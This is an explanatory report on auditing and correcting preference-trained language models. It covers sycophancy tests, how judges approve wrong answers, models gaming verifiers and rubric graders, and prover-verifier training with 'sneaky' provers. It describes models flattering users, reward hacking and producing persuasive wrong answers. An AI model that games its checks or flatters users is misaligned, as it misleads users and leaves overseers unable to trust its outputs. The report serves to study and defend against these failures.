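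A single message is also an easier test than a user who keeps pushing. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a second language model played a user who argued, pleaded or cited their own experience over five messages, for instance to get help with manipulating test data at work. An AI judge then scored the whole conversation on whether the tested model's judgements followed the evidence. GPT-6 Astra failed 107 of 390 conversations (27%), and Claude Fable 5.1 failed 190 of 386 (49%). These rates don't estimate how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use, because the team drafted every scenario twice and, where it could, kept a version that another model had failed. The judge also counted faults that a narrower definition of sycophancy would leave out, such as burying a clear objection among minor edits.

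An instruction to put accuracy first cut the failures to 12 for GPT-6 Astra and 28 for Claude Fable 5.1. It also made the replies colder, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed. Pulipaka and colleagues scored this separately, by whether a reply acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also found that a chat model made the fewest wrong changes to its answers with an objective persona and the most with a strongly sycophantic one. Instructions don't work equally well on every model. Shi and colleagues tried eight on GPT-4o-mini, and even with the best one, it sided with the user on 89% of the questions in an opinion test.

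Researchers have not yet settled whether a model can be warm without becoming less accurate. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), more agreeable personas were more sycophantic in nine of 13 models, which suggests that the two traits are linked in most models but not all. The training method in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) made models safer and warmer than the originals, though their scores on a general knowledge test fell modestly. Shi and colleagues got an encouraging result with one older model, GPT-4o-mini. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave it its best trivia score of any instruction and lowered its mathematics score by only about one point.

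Users may also be able to get warmth without agreement. In the first of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, whether the reply took people's side affected how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends. A friendly, human-sounding style had no significant effect on either.

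## Checking accuracy and correcting the objective

Developers usually notice garbled summaries after reading a few outputs. Wen and colleagues warn that such spot checks can miss persuasive errors, because developers may accept the same wrong answers as their human judges. To measure how often that happens, a team needs questions with known answers.

### An audit with known answers

The audit compares a model before and after preference training:

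1. Before training, the team sets aside questions whose answers it can establish by a slower, more reliable method than its judges will use, such as a full set of tests or several experts with no time limit. It keeps these questions out of all training data.
2. The old and new versions of the model both answer every question.
3. Judges who supplied no training data assess the answers in random order, without knowing which version wrote them. No judge sees the same question twice, because practice on one answer would help with the other.
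4. The judges get about as much time, and the same tools, as real users will have.
5. For each version, the team counts how many right answers and how many wrong answers the judges approved.

In this invented example, the team has 400 questions, and both versions answer half of them correctly.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 160 of 200 (80%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
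| Wrong answers approved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| All answers approved | 240 of 400 (60%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 170 of 300 (57%) |

Of the 60 extra approvals, 50 went to wrong answers, so users who rely on their own judgement are now worse off. A team that tracked only approval would see a gain of 15 points and miss this.

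Before training, judges approved right answers twice as often as wrong ones, so their approval doubled the odds that an answer was right, from 1:1 to 2:1. After training, approval multiplies the odds by only 85/65, or about 1.3. The model would have to answer about 60% of the questions correctly, instead of 50%, for an approved answer to be as likely to be right as it was before. Rejection is also slightly less informative, since the share of rejected answers that are wrong has fallen from 75% to 70%.

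If the new version is more accurate, its remaining wrong answers may be mostly on hard questions, where judges would miss more errors anyway. The team should then compare false positive rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did.

Recording how sure the judges are also helps. Wen and colleagues had theirs choose a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. After RLHF, people judging answers about a passage accepted more wrong ones with 100% confidence, while people judging programs mostly accepted faulty ones at 75%. The payment scheme deliberately discouraged judges from choosing 50%, so these figures are not true probabilities. A team that wants probabilities can deduct pay in proportion to the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Judges then earn the most, on average, by reporting what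 they believe.

### Sample size and realistic conditions

Only wrong answers contribute to the false positive rate, so their number matters more than the total number of questions. Suppose the rate rises from p₁ to p₂, and the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. By a standard approximation, it needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

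wrong answers from each version.

| Rise in false positive rate | Wrong answers needed | Questions needed if half the answers are wrong | Questions needed if a tenth are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 65% | 59 | 118 | 590 |
| 40% to 50% | 385 | 770 | 3,850 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,530 | 3,060 | 15,300 |

Wen and colleagues used 250 questions per task. If half of the answers are wrong, an audit of that size reliably detects only rises of about 17 percentage points or more. More accurate models need larger audits because judges see fewer wrong answers per question asked. A team can save effort by choosing harder questions, as long as it weights the results to match ordinary use before reporting overall accuracy.

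The number of judges matters too, because one person's verdicts all reflect the same habits. Wen and colleagues' programming task had only ten judges, and the test for a rise in their error rates gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The reading task had 35 judges, and the p-value was 0.003 for both rewards.

Results from plain questions may not apply to a user who is upset or in a hurry. For example, the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained lost the most accuracy when the user expressed both a feeling and a false belief. Auditors can therefore ask each question several ways: plainly, with a stated feeling, with a mistaken belief, and after a description of the user like one a chat model's memory might supply. They should also run some conversations for several messages, with a user who keeps objecting.

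Rewording the question tests the model, but the judge is still calm and reading about somebody else's problem. A team can get closer to real use by having some participants bring their own questions, then checking the facts in the replies. It can also give half of the judges a realistic time limit and the other half much longer. If the judges with more time catch errors that the others miss, the time limit was the problem. If both groups miss them, the judges need better tools or more expertise.

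### Rewards that a program can check

If the audit finds that judges approve too many wrong answers, the most direct remedy is to reward correctness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares each answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. Wen and colleagues' control experiment is evidence that this helps.

A checking program can also miss faults in an answer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones went east. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it has a red car". Some models instead listed each train's direction (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west). A checker that tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train accepts such a list. In a less obvious version, GPT-5 wrote something that looked like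 a rule but named the individual cars.

To detect the trick, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, kept their colours and other features, and tested the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained on verifiable rewards, produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which the researchers say were not, produced none. Harder tasks and longer reasoning made the trick more common. Across all models, it appeared 40 times in the test's ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 mini used it 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high.

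Those models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so to get better evidence of the cause, the team trained two copies of one model and changed only the checker. With the ordinary checker, the reward and the score on renamed trains diverged partway through training, and the gap kept growing. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. The renaming test catches only answers that depend on names, so a rule that happened to fit these particular trains because of an irrelevant colour would still pass.

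Developers can look for such weaknesses before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a 2026 paper, recommends fuzzing the checker, or feeding it many faulty or unusual outputs to see which it accepts. A checker for code might run only the tests the model can see, or accept printed text as proof that a program works.

Some errors in a checker do much more damage than others. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two fixes removed the same number of errors from a checker, but the resulting true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. Models gamed the checker more when the same trick worked on more prompts. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed this effect, which suggests that success with a trick on one prompt teaches the model to use it on others. A team should therefore first fix the errors that a single trick can exploit across many prompts.

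An exact checker can still be useful when it is too slow or too narrow to provide the whole reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checkers while an exact one scored every output, which showed the two scores diverging during training. Training on one "optimistic" checker produced a lower true reward than training on the exact one in every repeat, and a second checker lowered it further. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses audit results to correct the training itself. This reduced gaming and raised correctness, but only in a simple setting where each decision stands alone.

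For many tasks, nobody can write an adequate checker. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When the team first tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. A program can confirm that a paper's code runs, but it can't easily assess whether the question was worth studying. The team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

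### Rubrics for open-ended answers

Where there is no single answer key, developers can write a rubric for each request. The reward is usually

total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Suppose a rubric for a question about fever gives 5 points for a safe dose, 3 for when to see a doctor and 2 for advice to drink fluids. An answer that gives a safe dose and says when to see a doctor, but leaves out fluids, gets 8/10. If it also claims that antibiotics cure every fever, it still gets 8/10, because no criterion covers antibiotics.

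Rubric training can go wrong because the grader misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models then graded the same answers.

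Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had newly marked as met. In the medical run with the weak grader, all three stronger models rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes, but both graders made the same kinds. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted things the answer merely implied, or accepted content that was only roughly on topic.

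Even with the strong grader, the rubric rewarded answers that judges rated worse when they didn't use it. The three judging models preferred the trained medical model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

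The rubrics' contents suggest why. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way an answer could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

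These judges were all AI models, so doctors might weigh completeness against length differently. The team also ran each kind of training only once and didn't test whether rebalancing the criteria would help. The strongly graded model's scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, kept rising as training continued. But 76% of HealthBench's weight is also for including things, so the rising scores don't rule out the same fault.

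Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to decide when to stop training without an outside judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores, whereas the training reward kept rising almost to the end. However, the measure can't reveal what the rubric omits. With the strong grader, it kept improving throughout training, even though judges without the rubric still preferred the original model.

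Other proposals make the grading harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programmed checks wherever possible, shows the grader only the information it needs for each criterion, and keeps different kinds of reward separate when combining them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger model from a different family to regrade answers every 20 training steps, and tracked the share of criteria that the training grader accepted but the stronger model rejected. The test questions were unlike those in training, because a model may have learned to satisfy its grader only on familiar ones.

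A rubric can also be one part of a larger reward with a veto for known faults, as in the reward Ban and colleagues used to train an image generator. One part of that reward relied on a language model to decide which prompts were strict enough to forbid additions. To check its decisions, two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with it on 89.5%. A team could check a few hundred rubric verdicts in a similar way to learn how far to trust its grader.

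### Helping the judges

Some questions need human judgement, but Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) show in *TASTE* that giving judges more time may not be enough to make them agree. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals, and allowed 90 minutes for five groups of three proposals. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance.

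The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared these scores with those of two researchers who had not joined the same discussion. Agreement across all the revised preferences was 49%, so discussion alone did not help. Among preferences held with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% afterwards. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

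The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Other researchers would agree with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. This method can supply labels for an audit when no answer key exists, but only for the clearer cases, and experts can agree and still be wrong.

TASTE also tests whether an AI model could replace the experts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched their labels on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 scored only just above chance. The other models' scores were all within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, but most of the other models tested this way did not improve consistently.

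Reversing the order of the proposals changed a model's estimated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, though only 18 pairs were suitable for this comparison. Developers who use AI judges should at least show every pair in both orders and compare the verdicts with experts' labels before using the verdicts for training.

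An AI model may be more useful as an assistant to a human judge. It can write tests for a program, divide a long task into parts, or write a critique that points out a possible error. The judge can then check a specific claim instead of searching the whole output. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help did not test it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here. A critique can also persuade a judge that a correct answer is wrong, so the audit should include both correct and incorrect answers.

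In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Each model is meant to expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews mixed evidence on whether debate helps judges. Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not make hurried judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues later found that human judges did better with debate than with a single argument equally likely to defend the right or the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that models trained only to be persuasive could help non-expert judges in a debate.

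Most of these studies used questions about a story, and much of the argument consisted of quotations that a program had verified, which made invented evidence easy to catch. Judges of a mathematical proof or a business plan would have fewer such quotations to rely on.

### Making accurate answers easier to check

Kirchner and colleagues tried to train a model to write solutions that a less capable reader can check. They used primary-school maths problems with known answers and repeated a cycle:

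1. A small model, the verifier, learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The verifier trains again with the new solutions included, so it learns to catch the latest tricks.

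In the mathematical version of this game, the helpful prover gets a higher reward for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that succeeds. This ordering distinguishes the method from training on approval.

Accuracy was highest when the team rewarded only correct answers, but people with limited time found those solutions hard to evaluate. Over successive rounds of prover–verifier training, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately, even though the verifier was only a small model. However, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. The method therefore produces a model that is better at misleading people, which developers must keep away from users. It also needs known answers during training, which are easy to get for primary-school maths.

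The model trained to give legible answers reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". It may be acceptable if users can discard doubtful answers, but not if they have to act on every answer.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the legibility tax by using two models. They train the first, the solver, only to be correct. The second, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator loses reward if it changes the final answer or makes a wrong answer especially convincing.

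| Model | Accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The advantage over the ordinary method is probably smaller than the table shows, because the ordinary method lost far more accuracy here than in the original experiment. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may have been another main cause of the loss. They also did not test the rewritten solutions on people. The rewrites generally became shorter and better organised, but that doesn't prove readers can spot the 43% that are wrong.

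Separating content from presentation can also work outside mathematics. An object detector can produce a tight box, for example, and a margin can be drawn around it for display. A chat model could settle the facts first and then adjust the tone. But the rewrite can still mislead by leaving something out, so auditors should test the version users will see.

### Choosing a check and a remedy

An answer key does little to identify replies that people like but that work against their interests. If somebody asks for advice about a quarrel, the team can ask people outside the dispute to assess the reply, then ask the user some weeks later what they did and how it turned out. These delayed reports are slow to collect, and it is hard to separate the effect of the advice from everything else that happened, so they suit launch decisions better than frequent training updates. OpenAI's promise to block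 launches over behaviour problems is a safeguard of this kind.

| Situation | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Being liked is the purpose, as with a decorative picture | Collect new votes during training from people whose votes did not train the reward | Stop when the votes stop improving, and veto known faults |
| Approval is evidence of correctness, as with a tax answer or a program | Run the audit with known answers and compare approval of right and wrong ones | Reward checked answers where possible. Elsewhere, use rubrics that penalise errors and give judges time, tools and critiques. Improve the presentation separately |
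| People may like what harms them, as with flattering advice | Repeat questions with feelings and false beliefs, get outside opinions, and follow up with users | Give immediate ratings less weight, reward accurate and candid replies, and block the launch if the problem remains |
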